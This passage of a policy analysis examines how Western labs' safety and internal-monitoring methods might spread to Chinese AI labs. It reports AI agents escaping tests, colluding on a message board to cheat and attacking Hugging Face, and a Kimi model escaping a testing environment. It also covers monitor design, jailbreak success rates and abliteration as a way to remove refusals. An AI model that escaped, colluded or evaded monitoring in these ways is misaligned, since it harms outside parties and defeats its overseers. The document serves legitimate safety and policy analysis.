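Many of these details appeared soon after something went wrong. OpenAI described its new monitoring system 28 days after it disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, and published the technical report eight days later. Anthropic's post came 32 days after it announced its three incidents. The post about the long-running model also followed misbehaviour, although OpenAI had fixed the problems and restored access several weeks before publishing it.

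But both companies had written about monitoring before the summer. In March, ScatterAI (2026) commented on a post about how OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents, and suggested that OpenAI might want to influence industry norms before regulators set the rules. Anthropic's February Risk Report included an appendix on monitoring staff use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In April, Anthropic published another risk update, with about three pages on evaluations of its automated offline monitoring.

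The sampling rates also came from a scheduled document. Anthropic expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and the August report appeared about six months after the February one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the report came out on 14 August and covered a period that ended on 15 July, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The report took later events into account, but Anthropic would have published a report without them.

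Incidents explain the timing of some disclosures better than others. Anthropic regularly reports on how its monitoring works, whereas OpenAI published its response times, its rule for pausing runs and the cost of monitoring only after the Hugging Face attack. With so few documents, this pattern could partly be coincidence. A lab that relied on other labs' disclosures after incidents would learn mostly about failures that outsiders had noticed, because a company has much less reason to explain how a monitor prevented an attack.

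Anthropic says that OpenAI's July disclosure prompted the investigation that led Anthropic to report three incidents of its own nine days later. OpenAI had not yet published its technical report, but knowing that agents had escaped from a competitor's test was enough to make Anthropic look for similar cases.

### What outside evaluators can publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. These evaluators could learn much more than the public does about how each lab monitors its models. Whether other labs benefit depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish, and earlier outside reviews give some idea of what that might include.

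The closest precedent is the investigation that OpenAI invited after the Hugging Face attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked at OpenAI for six days in total. Two of them came from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their findings fill 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report. They found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

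OpenAI appears to have limited the investigation more by setting its scope than by removing text. Fortune reports that the company asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The web version of the study gives a longer period, starting on 26 June, but even that leaves out the agents' first messages in May and the alert on 19 July. The investigators also concentrated on what the agents did and why, so another lab can learn from the study what a monitor should look for, but much less about how to build one.

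METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports using evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) says that the company removed some text because it might help people misuse its models, and some because it was commercially sensitive. METR could read the full text and comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private document with an internal review of the report and some results of monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating the company's research. METR told readers what kinds of evidence it had seen, which helps the public judge how much to trust Anthropic but doesn't show engineers at other labs how to build similar monitoring.

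Embedded evaluators working under similar terms would make the labs more accountable without spreading much know-how. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants more freedom for outside investigators, so that independent researchers can lead or review investigations of the worst cases, run the models and analyse their training data. An organisation that has seen several labs' monitoring systems could also publish general advice without revealing which lab had which weakness.

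### Why a monitor is harder to copy than a classifier

A chemical weapons classifier mostly evaluates text. A request for a nerve agent recipe is equally dangerous whether someone sends it to Claude or to Kimi, so another lab can reuse the published rules. An internal monitor, however, has to determine whether an agent was allowed to do what it did. Deleting a hundred jobs is fine if the agent started them but a serious incident if they belong to someone else. Telling the difference requires information about who gave the agent its task, what permissions it had and who owned the jobs, and every company stores this information differently.

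The monitor also has to connect to every tool staff can use to run a model. Anthropic's coverage ranges from all traffic on some tools to almost none on others, even though the company has worked on this for longer than a newcomer would have. Another lab could copy Anthropic's sampling rates exactly and still miss an employee who uses software that keeps no log. DeepSeek could start with its sandbox logs, but it would still need a way to review them and people who could act on the results.

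The authority to pause a run is perhaps the hardest part to copy. In June, OpenAI's responders knew what the agents were doing but advised that the test did not need to stop, so a better detector would not have changed their advice. Under the new rule, staff must pause a run unless they can show the alarm is false. This addresses the problem directly and is easy to state, but it works only if managers accept that a false alarm may interrupt an expensive training run. OpenAI is still defining which teams must take part in a response and who may pause work or approve a restart.

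Labs also need examples of misbehaviour to test a monitor. OpenAI could replay tasks on which its own model had gone wrong. A lab whose agents are less capable, or whose staff have not been looking, may have few such examples, though published incidents can partly make up for the shortage. Anthropic built simulated scenarios from details OpenAI had published about the Hugging Face attack. It then deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty training environments and ran it through the scenarios. This model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems. None of the public Claude models Anthropic tested behaved as badly. A Chinese lab could build similar scenarios from the same public account.

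Some other precautions are just as easy to adopt. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among these. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every task is solvable before they begin. It also asks them to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a model that is told it has no internet access may conclude that the real websites it reaches are simulated.

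## How else can unpublished know-how reach Chinese labs?

Much of what OpenAI and Anthropic have learned about monitoring their models exists only in internal documents and in the memories of their staff. A Chinese lab could still get some of it by hiring those staff, talking to people who know them, running software that Western organisations have released, studying the models, or reading what companies must disclose by law. If enough know-how spreads in these ways, secrecy will not keep the methods from Chinese labs.

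### Researchers who change employers

Tacit knowledge spreads best through people who have it, as it did with the TEA laser, and the same may be true of knowing how to run a monitoring system. Someone who has answered a monitor's alerts for a year knows which alerts are usually harmless and which fixes the team tried and abandoned.

The best-known researcher to make such a move is Yao Shunyu. He studied at Tsinghua and Princeton and joined OpenAI in 2024, where he worked on AI agents (Yu, 2026). In December 2025, Tencent made him its chief AI scientist. It also put him in charge of two new departments, one for AI infrastructure and one for large language models (Caixin Global, 2026). In July 2026, a source at Tencent said the company had hired a second former OpenAI researcher, Tian Yonglong, to work on models that process images as well as text (Zheng, 2026).

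Tencent apparently wanted both men for their skill at building models, and there is no public evidence that either brought safety methods with him. Yao does discuss the risks publicly, though. Ding and Anderson report that he told an audience in Hong Kong in November 2026 that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do harm. Tencent weakened Hy4's hacking abilities, but Yao's time at OpenAI may not be the reason. Shortly before the model's release, China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, which explains the decision at least as well.

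A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date. Yao had left OpenAI by December 2025, and OpenAI redesigned its internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. He may know how the company monitored its agents in 2025, but he can't have seen the new system from the inside.

Contracts and trade-secret law restrict what a researcher can take to a new job. California does not enforce most non-compete clauses, so an OpenAI researcher can join a competitor straight away, but must still keep OpenAI's confidential information secret. American trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, as long as its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. It does not stop people from using their general skills and experience. A former OpenAI employee could use good judgement about how to test an agent, but could not hand over a classifier's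 thresholds or a list of jailbreaks that still work. A company can also claim knowledge of which approaches failed as a trade secret, but it would struggle to prove that a former employee had used it.

The penalties for taking trade secrets can be severe. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files would have helped someone build computing power rather than safeguards, but a safety researcher moving from San Francisco to Shenzhen would still have good reason to be careful about what they said.

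Few people at Chinese labs have worked at an American one. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected (2026), met many young researchers at the leading Chinese labs and found that most had studied only in China. Visa rules probably reduce the number further. An article on Fudan University's website describes a well-known professor who returned to China partly because Western countries were increasingly refusing visas to his Chinese doctoral students.

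A single experienced recruit could still influence several companies. Chinese researchers told the American researcher Nathan Lambert that moving between labs was normal (*Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Interconnects). A former OpenAI employee has described breakthroughs spreading informally among people at different labs, which is much easier when they live in the same city. Know-how that reaches one lab in Beijing could spread to others there in the same way.

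### Visits and conferences

Between 26 April and 4 May 2026, a group of AI writers and researchers from the United States and Britain visited most of the leading Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. According to afraw's *Mandate of AI*, an organisation called SAIL arranged the trip, which covered Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

Lab staff were eager to exchange technical knowledge with their visitors, according to China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*. The companies also saw the visit as publicity. An anonymous source told *The Beijing News* that the labs had more practical experience than the visitors, but that the visit was a good opportunity to spread Chinese models' influence abroad.

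After questioning one lab's researchers for nearly two hours, the visitors told them in return roughly how many GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, OpenAI has for each researcher. Xu writes that the hosts' "jaws literally dropped". A visitor could pass on a fact about safety just as quickly, such as the share of its computing power that a lab uses for monitoring. A safety team in Hangzhou could cite that figure when asking for a bigger budget.

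But these visitors probably knew little about unpublished safeguards. White's *Eight Days in China* names travelling companions from AI2 and Prime Intellect, two American organisations that build open models. People who work on internal monitoring at OpenAI or Anthropic would have known more, but would also have been under stricter orders not to share it.

Teaching a skill also takes longer than a short visit allows. Physicists outside Russia failed for about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of how long sapphire keeps vibrating after it is struck. Collins found that a group in Glasgow succeeded after its members and the Russians had spent time in each other's laboratories. A Chinese lab could learn from a conversation over pizza that session-wide monitoring is worthwhile, but its staff would still need practice to learn how to run it.

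When safety came up, lab staff mostly talked about problems they already had. About two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a developer who trained agents told the China Chatbot writer that the main challenge was stopping the agent from hacking websites. At least one Chinese team therefore ran into a similar problem on its own and had been working on it for months. It may have had both a practical reason to build a monitor and its own examples of misbehaviour to test it on.

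The hosts were less interested in long-term risks. Lambert found that far fewer Chinese than American researchers had opinions about them, and several told Xu's group that making AI safe was a job for the government. These impressions come from a few people at each company, some of them in formal meetings where the hosts wanted to look good. They may be a poor guide to what a lab's security staff think.

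Conferences seem to matter less than they used to. More than one lab told Xu's group that looking for ideas at academic conferences had become a waste of time, because submission is so slow that the papers lag behind the latest research. People can still meet at conferences, and White has hosted Chinese researchers at the PyTorch Conference, named for a widely used software tool for building AI models. Someone who meets an American engineer there can ask questions later, which isn't possible with a published paper.

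Chinese specialists also visit American labs. In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, briefed OpenAI's technical staff in San Francisco on Chinese approaches to AI safety. According to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026), which cites Politico, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Google DeepMind has also joined discussions that Concordia hosted. The reported topics were research, risk and policy, and Concordia would have had to relay any engineering advice to Chinese labs. But regular meetings could build the contacts and trust people need before they share anything more practical.

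### Tools and rules that anyone can download

Besides gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's downloadable classifier, Western organisations have released several tools for testing models, which developers can run without knowing everything the authors knew.

The UK's AI Security Institute published Inspect, its software for running such tests, in 2024. A test in Inspect has three parts:

1. a dataset of tasks
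2. a "solver", which controls how the model attempts each task and which tools it can use
3. a "scorer", which judges the result

Inspect can run an agent's commands in a sandbox, and it logs what the agent did. A Chinese lab can use Inspect with its own models and questions without asking permission.

Anthropic built its auditing tool Petri on top of Inspect and released it in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an AI agent discovering that its employer is hiding a chemical spill. An "auditor" model then plays the people and tools involved, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. A "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception, so that people can read the worst cases first. Anthropic supplied 111 starting scenarios with the first version and tried them on 14 models.

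ControlArena, which the institute developed with Redwood Research, is closer to internal monitoring. It contains simulated workplaces in which a model has an ordinary job and a hidden, harmful task. Researchers can measure how often a monitor catches the harmful task and how often it raises a false alarm. A lab could use it to test a monitor before its own agents misbehave. But the simulated workplaces are much simpler than real ones, so Alibaba would still have to adapt the monitor to its own systems.

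Anthropic also published its constitution for Claude in January 2026, under a licence that lets anyone copy it for any purpose. The constitution describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants the model to have, and is separate from the lists of topics used to train constitutional classifiers. DeepSeek could use the whole document and learn from the explanations that accompany many of the rules. It would not get the training examples Anthropic made from the document, or the experiments that showed which kinds of example worked.

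Some evidence suggests that this kind of material reaches Chinese developers. The developer who was trying to stop an agent from hacking websites said the team had written its own safety framework but also drawn on METR's work. METR publishes much of its research, so the team did not need inside information from an American lab.

### What a model's answers reveal

Anyone who can use Claude or ChatGPT can learn something about its safety training. A team could send thousands of questions, ranging from harmless to plainly dangerous, and record which ones the model refuses and what safer help it offers instead. The answers would show roughly where the developer set the limits. The team could then write training examples that follow the same pattern, but it would have to work out for itself how to train a model that keeps to those limits when users try to get around them.

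Distillation can also pass on refusals, because the new model learns to imitate the copied answers. But a company that wants better programming skills has little reason to ask the original model about nerve agents, and may delete any refusals because they don't teach programming. American labs have warned that foreign adversaries could use distillation to make models without the original safety guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The labs have a commercial interest in saying this, but it fits the way distillation works.

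The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax give a sense of the numbers. At the 0.05 per cent refusal rate from Anthropic's December 2025 trial, they would have produced about 8,000 refusals:

16,000,000 × 0.0005 = 8,000

The 8,000 refusals would not show which rule each request had broken, and some would be false alarms. Astroware also generated over 150 times as many examples to train its open classifier.

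A model might also pass on traits that aren't visible in its answers. In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic found that a model trained on another model's output could pick up that model's preferences, even from lists of numbers. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different base models. DeepSeek and Moonshot train their own base models, so their models probably couldn't pick up Claude's caution this way.

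The classifiers around a model are much harder to copy through its answers. The activations that Anthropic's probe uses stay on the company's servers. When a safeguard interrupts an answer, the user does not see the probe's score, the threshold, or whether a second classifier made the decision. A team could collect blocked and allowed questions and train a substitute on them, but it would have to send many dangerous requests, which could easily get its accounts banned. The substitute would also reproduce Anthropic's mistakes.

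Internal monitoring leaves even less evidence in a model's answers, because customers never see the activity it covers. A Chinese lab would not find out how many alerts reach a person each week, however many questions it asked Claude.

American labs also try to keep Chinese companies from using their models at all. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to any company, wherever it is based, that is more than 50 per cent owned by companies from unsupported countries such as China. The ban now covers, for example, a Chinese company's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore.

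Some Chinese researchers use Claude despite the bans. Lambert writes that all those who discussed their programming tools mentioned building with it. They can therefore see the same safety features as any customer, such as Claude Code asking for permission before it runs certain commands. Companies can also buy conversations from third parties without opening an account. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct distillation.

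Governments can cut off access more abruptly. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide, according to Fortune (2026). That stopped everyone, including Chinese developers, from studying those models.

Access bans may hinder open safety research more than they hinder covert copying. A university group that wants to publish a comparison of Claude's and Qwen's safeguards can't easily admit to using a forbidden account, whereas a company distilling Claude doesn't plan to publish its methods. According to the article on Fudan's website, limits on model access and data are making a lack of collaboration normal. Researchers quoted there fear losing the shared benchmarks and evidence that they need to govern AI safely.

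### What the law makes public

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk".

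| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Public | A framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model that summarises the risk assessments | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Officials only | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models, normally every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents | The full framework and model reports, reports of serious incidents, and technical documentation on request |
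| What companies may remove from public documents | Details whose removal protects trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |

SB 53 is unusual in covering models that a company uses only internally. The company must explain in its public framework how it manages the risks of that use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Companies send their more specific assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, and these are exempt from the state's public records law. A Chinese engineer could therefore learn a company's general approach to internal monitoring, but not the results of its risk assessments.

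Both sets of rules let companies leave out the details that another developer would need most. A company could remove a classifier's threshold, for example, because publishing it could help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. SB 53 at least requires the company to describe what kind of information it removed, justify the removal as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

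In December 2025, Anthropic published its framework for complying with SB 53, which explains how the company assesses and reduces several catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is more useful to anyone building a monitor because it gives sampling rates for internal traffic, but SB 53 does not require such figures. So far, the law has done more to make companies state their policies than to spread their technical methods.

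New rules could change this a little. In November 2026, California announced proposals for independent monitors at AI labs and for emergency shutdowns, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The monitors' reports might stay private, but the rules would be public. If California specified who must be able to stop a model and how quickly, a Chinese lab could copy that procedure from the law.

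### The Frontier Model Forum

American labs have another way to share safety information without publishing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit founded in 2023, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

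- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting training data
- threats, such as the people who try to break into or manipulate models, and their techniques
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

Members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. For a member, these collections could partly replace the red-team exchanges that Anthropic has not released, but a lab outside the Forum would have to pay people to produce its own. The Forum also arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic had already published, so they didn't have to come across the paper themselves.

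The three categories cover dangers more clearly than defences. A member could warn the others that agents were escaping from a test, but the public description does not require it to explain how its monitor caught them. The Forum says its system protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. It has not published the full agreement, so outsiders have to rely on its own account of how well the exchange works.

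Membership in the Frontier Model Forum does not formally depend on nationality. The Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) lists the requirements as the expertise and resources to build or deploy frontier models at scale, a documented record of safety work, and a clear intention to contribute. DeepSeek and Alibaba would easily meet the first requirement. The second would be harder for companies that publish few safety results, even if they do more testing in private.

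Politics is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the Forum to share information about distillation by Chinese companies, so a Chinese member would be joining an organisation that helps its competitors detect this distillation. Chinese state media have also criticised a more recent plan for American labs to coordinate the pace of AI development. *China Daily* wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

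The Forum may let some information out. In February 2026 it said it wanted to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, but it did not name them. It has also used the exchange to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker, and to build datasets for testing how models answer them. Another lab writing classifier rules for biology would find the guidance and datasets very useful. The Forum promised to share more about this work later in the year, but it expects to keep some material private because publishing it would be dangerous.

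Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). FINRA publishes its rules. If the new body also published its standards for classifiers and internal monitoring, Chinese labs could read them without becoming members.

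## Do Chinese labs adopt the methods that are published, and what else holds them back?

Alibaba provides the clearest evidence that published safety work reaches Chinese labs. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the safety classifier that Alibaba's Qwen team lets anyone download. It was published in October, nine months after Anthropic's first paper on constitutional classifiers, and cites that paper along with earlier classifiers from Meta, Google and the American research institute AI2.

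### How Qwen3Guard works

Qwen3Guard comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and covers 119 languages and dialects. One version reads a complete message or answer and labels it safe, unsafe or controversial. The last label is for content that some companies would block and others would allow. Developers can choose to treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

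The team had few natural examples of controversial content, so it used disagreement between classifiers to find more. It split its training data in half and trained two classifiers on each half. It changed the proportions of safe and unsafe examples to make one classifier strict and the other lenient. Each pair then labelled the half it was not trained on, and the team marked an example as controversial when the two labels conflicted.

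The training data contains more than 1.19 million examples, about 27 per cent of them in Chinese and 22 per cent in English. The team started from a written policy, divided it into narrow topics and had language models write messages on each one. It paired some dangerous requests with similarly worded harmless ones, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. The team generated harmful answers with a Qwen model that had not yet had safety training, because the finished models usually refuse.

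Anthropic's method has most of the same steps, but Alibaba could have got them elsewhere. The technique for generating messages comes from a 2023 academic paper, and Meta's classifier, Llama Guard, is also older than Anthropic's. The citations show that Alibaba's engineers knew Anthropic's work, but not how much they relied on it.

The largest version did better on average than the six earlier classifiers the team tested. The table gives average F1 scores, out of 100.

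| Test material | Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | Best earlier classifier |
|---|---|---|
| English messages | 90.0 | 87.0 |
| English answers | 83.9 | 79.9 |
| Chinese messages | 85.1 | 68.4 |
| Chinese answers | 87.1 | 63.0 |

These averages slightly overstate Qwen3Guard's performance, because they use whichever mode scored higher on each test. The large lead in Chinese also depends heavily on a test of politically sensitive topics that Alibaba wrote itself. On the political messages, Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 and the best earlier classifier scored 48.3. Without those messages, its lead in Chinese falls from about 17 points to 5.

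The other version of Qwen3Guard checks an answer while the main model is still writing it. To train this version, the team had to find the token at which each harmful answer became harmful. They cut the answer off at every token and had several models write endings. They labelled a token as the turning point if at least 85 per cent of the completed answers were unsafe or controversial and a separate model also judged the text up to that token unsafe. The second check is necessary because a model may add a harmful ending to a harmless opening.

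Checking each token lowers the F1 score by about two points. In about 86 per cent of 813 test answers, the first flagged token was in the sentence that human reviewers had chosen. Zhao and colleagues argue that their labels are more accurate than those in earlier work, including Anthropic's. They could not compare their classifier directly with Anthropic's, because Anthropic has not released it.

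Qwen3Guard is much less specialised than Anthropic's classifiers. It has a category for politically sensitive topics but no separate one for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it puts help with weapons in the same category as depictions of violence. The team tested Qwen3Guard on fixed sets of messages, and warns that attackers may get past it by rewording or disguising a request. Alibaba has therefore adopted the general idea of a classifier safeguard, but has not shown that Qwen3Guard can withstand the kind of determined attacker Anthropic had in mind.

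### Training with the classifier, and a risk to monitoring

The Qwen team also used Qwen3Guard to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to be safer. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model answered a harmful request and received a reward based on h, a score for helpfulness from another model:

- min(−10, h) if the reasoning or the answer was unsafe
- min(−5, h) if the model refused
- h otherwise

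The penalty for refusing trains the model to look for a safe way to help. When the team rewarded safety alone, the model refused about 97 per cent of test requests. With the full formula and reasoning mode switched off, it refused 5.3 per cent, and its share of safe responses rose from 64.7 to 98.1 per cent according to AI2's classifier. When a large Qwen model judged the responses, the share was lower, rising from 47.5 to 86.5 per cent. The model also lost some ability, with its score on a difficult science test in reasoning mode falling from 55.9 to 51.2.

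This use of a classifier suits open-weight models well, because the caution ends up in the weights.

But the reward also punishes unsafe reasoning, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI try to avoid training on the chain of thought. OpenAI researchers had published evidence for avoiding it in March 2025. Alibaba still had a good reason to do it, because users of an open-weight model can read the reasoning, and dangerous instructions are as useful there as in the answer.

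Chinese reviewers have also treated models' reasoning as content from which objectionable material should be removed. According to ChinAI, the government institute CAICT and the company Ant Group found sensitive material in 6 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and called it a "new type of content security risk". If regulators expect reasoning to contain nothing objectionable, labs will be tempted to train models to leave such material out. That would make reading a model's reasoning, one of the main methods of internal monitoring, less reliable.

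### Other Chinese labs

Other Chinese developers have described their safety practices in less detail. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, DeepSeek says it uses safety data in training, and it advises developers to limit what AI agents may do and require human approval for significant operations. Tencent has a safety framework covering data, algorithms and operations. These principles are sensible but don't show which methods the companies use or how well they work.

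Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has done more on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it tested 18 models in seven areas of severe risk, according to QOSHE's copy of the *Foreign Affairs* essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026). It found biological and chemical risks in most of the models, and signs that several would deceive people strategically. Chinese developers could therefore read about these dangers in Chinese research.

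Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have also developed SCM, a detector similar to a probe. *NExT-Guard* (2026), a paper on checking answers as a model writes them, describes SCM as typically reading the main model's internal activations. No frontier lab in China is publicly known to run a constitutional classifier or a probe on its own chatbot, or to review its agents' chains of thought in the way OpenAI does, though a lab could do any of these without announcing it.

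### What independent tests found

Outside tests can show whether a model's safeguards work even when its developer has published nothing about them. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluated three DeepSeek models and four American ones. It considered DeepSeek-R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 still answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. AI agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

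The results cover only the model, not the risk control system that DeepSeek runs around its own chatbot. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran the weights itself rather than using DeepSeek's online service. CAISI also had a political task, since it ran the evaluation in response to a directive from President Trump's AI Action Plan. The commerce secretary then used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

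Politics probably doesn't explain the weakness, though, because Chinese testers have found something similar. According to ChinAI, CAICT found that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often under attack.

DeepSeek's newer model, V4-Pro, has the same problem. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that it refused every harmful request they made directly, but that their jailbreaks worked at least 98 per cent of the time in every area they tested. They used DeepSeek's official API, so any filter the company ran there also failed to stop the jailbreaks. One of the jailbreaks was already public and had worked on the previous model, so DeepSeek could have found it and trained against it without any American secret.

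Z.ai has done better in some respects. In the tests described in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public attacks hijacked an agent running on GLM-5.2. The model lasted longer than other open-weight models against new attacks generated by software, but not as long as the American models.

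GLM-5.2's safeguards were much weaker when a request did not sound malicious. It refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than the other Chinese models. The American models had their developers' classifiers switched on, while GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 ran without any outer safeguard. The comparison is fair for someone choosing a model to run at home, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai's refusal training is worse than Anthropic's, because the American results combine the effects of training and classifiers.

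Kimi K3 was a more serious case because it is more capable. In July 2026, British and American government testers jointly found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a much harder target.

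The following month K3 escaped from a testing environment, as the American congressman Khanna (2026) noted in a letter to the Commerce Department. Ding and Anderson report that the environment belonged to the UK's AI Security Institute and that K3 did not try to break into other companies' websites, unlike the American models in some of that summer's incidents.

In all of these tests, Chinese models were easier to misuse than American ones with safeguards on. An article in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* goes further and claims that Chinese developers neither evaluate their models rigorously nor publish extensive documentation. Qwen3Guard and DeepSeek's paper in *Nature* are counterexamples, and GLM-5.2 shows that Chinese labs differ from one another.

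### Moonshot's review and the weaker hackers

Moonshot received a warning about its safeguards in the summer of 2026, after Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found that jailbreaks could get Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. Ghosh, in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*, notes that Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work, so the finding shows that the safeguards failed but not how much harm could have followed.

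Mindgard told Moonshot about its findings on 27 July, the day by which Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights, and published the findings on 12 September. According to 24 Chasa's *Китайски AI модел е дал инструкции за биологични оръжия и убийства*, which cites the BBC, Moonshot asked for more details only after the BBC had contacted it, and then began an internal review. Moonshot said that it welcomed outside testing and that, in its own tests, its models usually refused such requests.

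The delay suggests that Moonshot lacked a good process for handling warnings from outsiders. Software companies have published advice on this for decades, so American secrecy can hardly be the cause.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot planned to publish the weights. Tencent released Hy4 in early November with similar reductions. These reductions stay with every downloaded copy, unlike a classifier, though a skilled attacker could try to train the missing skills back in.

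The timing makes it hard to identify the cause. Moonshot had just been through the Mindgard review and K3's escape. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The Chinese government's draft export ban on tools for attacking critical infrastructure also dates from October, and Ding and Anderson present the new models as following it. The draft could also restrict the use abroad of language models that officials consider "world-leading".

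The draft ban gives companies a commercial reason to weaken their models, since a model with strong hacking skills might become illegal to export. The ban need not reflect concern for foreign victims. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees hacking skills as strategic assets. If he is right, a lab might weaken the version it exports and keep a stronger one in China. Either way, at least two large labs changed how they released models within weeks, without waiting for an American lab to publish a method.

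### Open weights and removable classifiers

Published classifiers don't protect downloaded copies of a model, which is one reason not to use them. Refusal training is harder to avoid, but CAISI points out that people can remove it too, for example by "abliteration", which alters the weights to suppress refusals.

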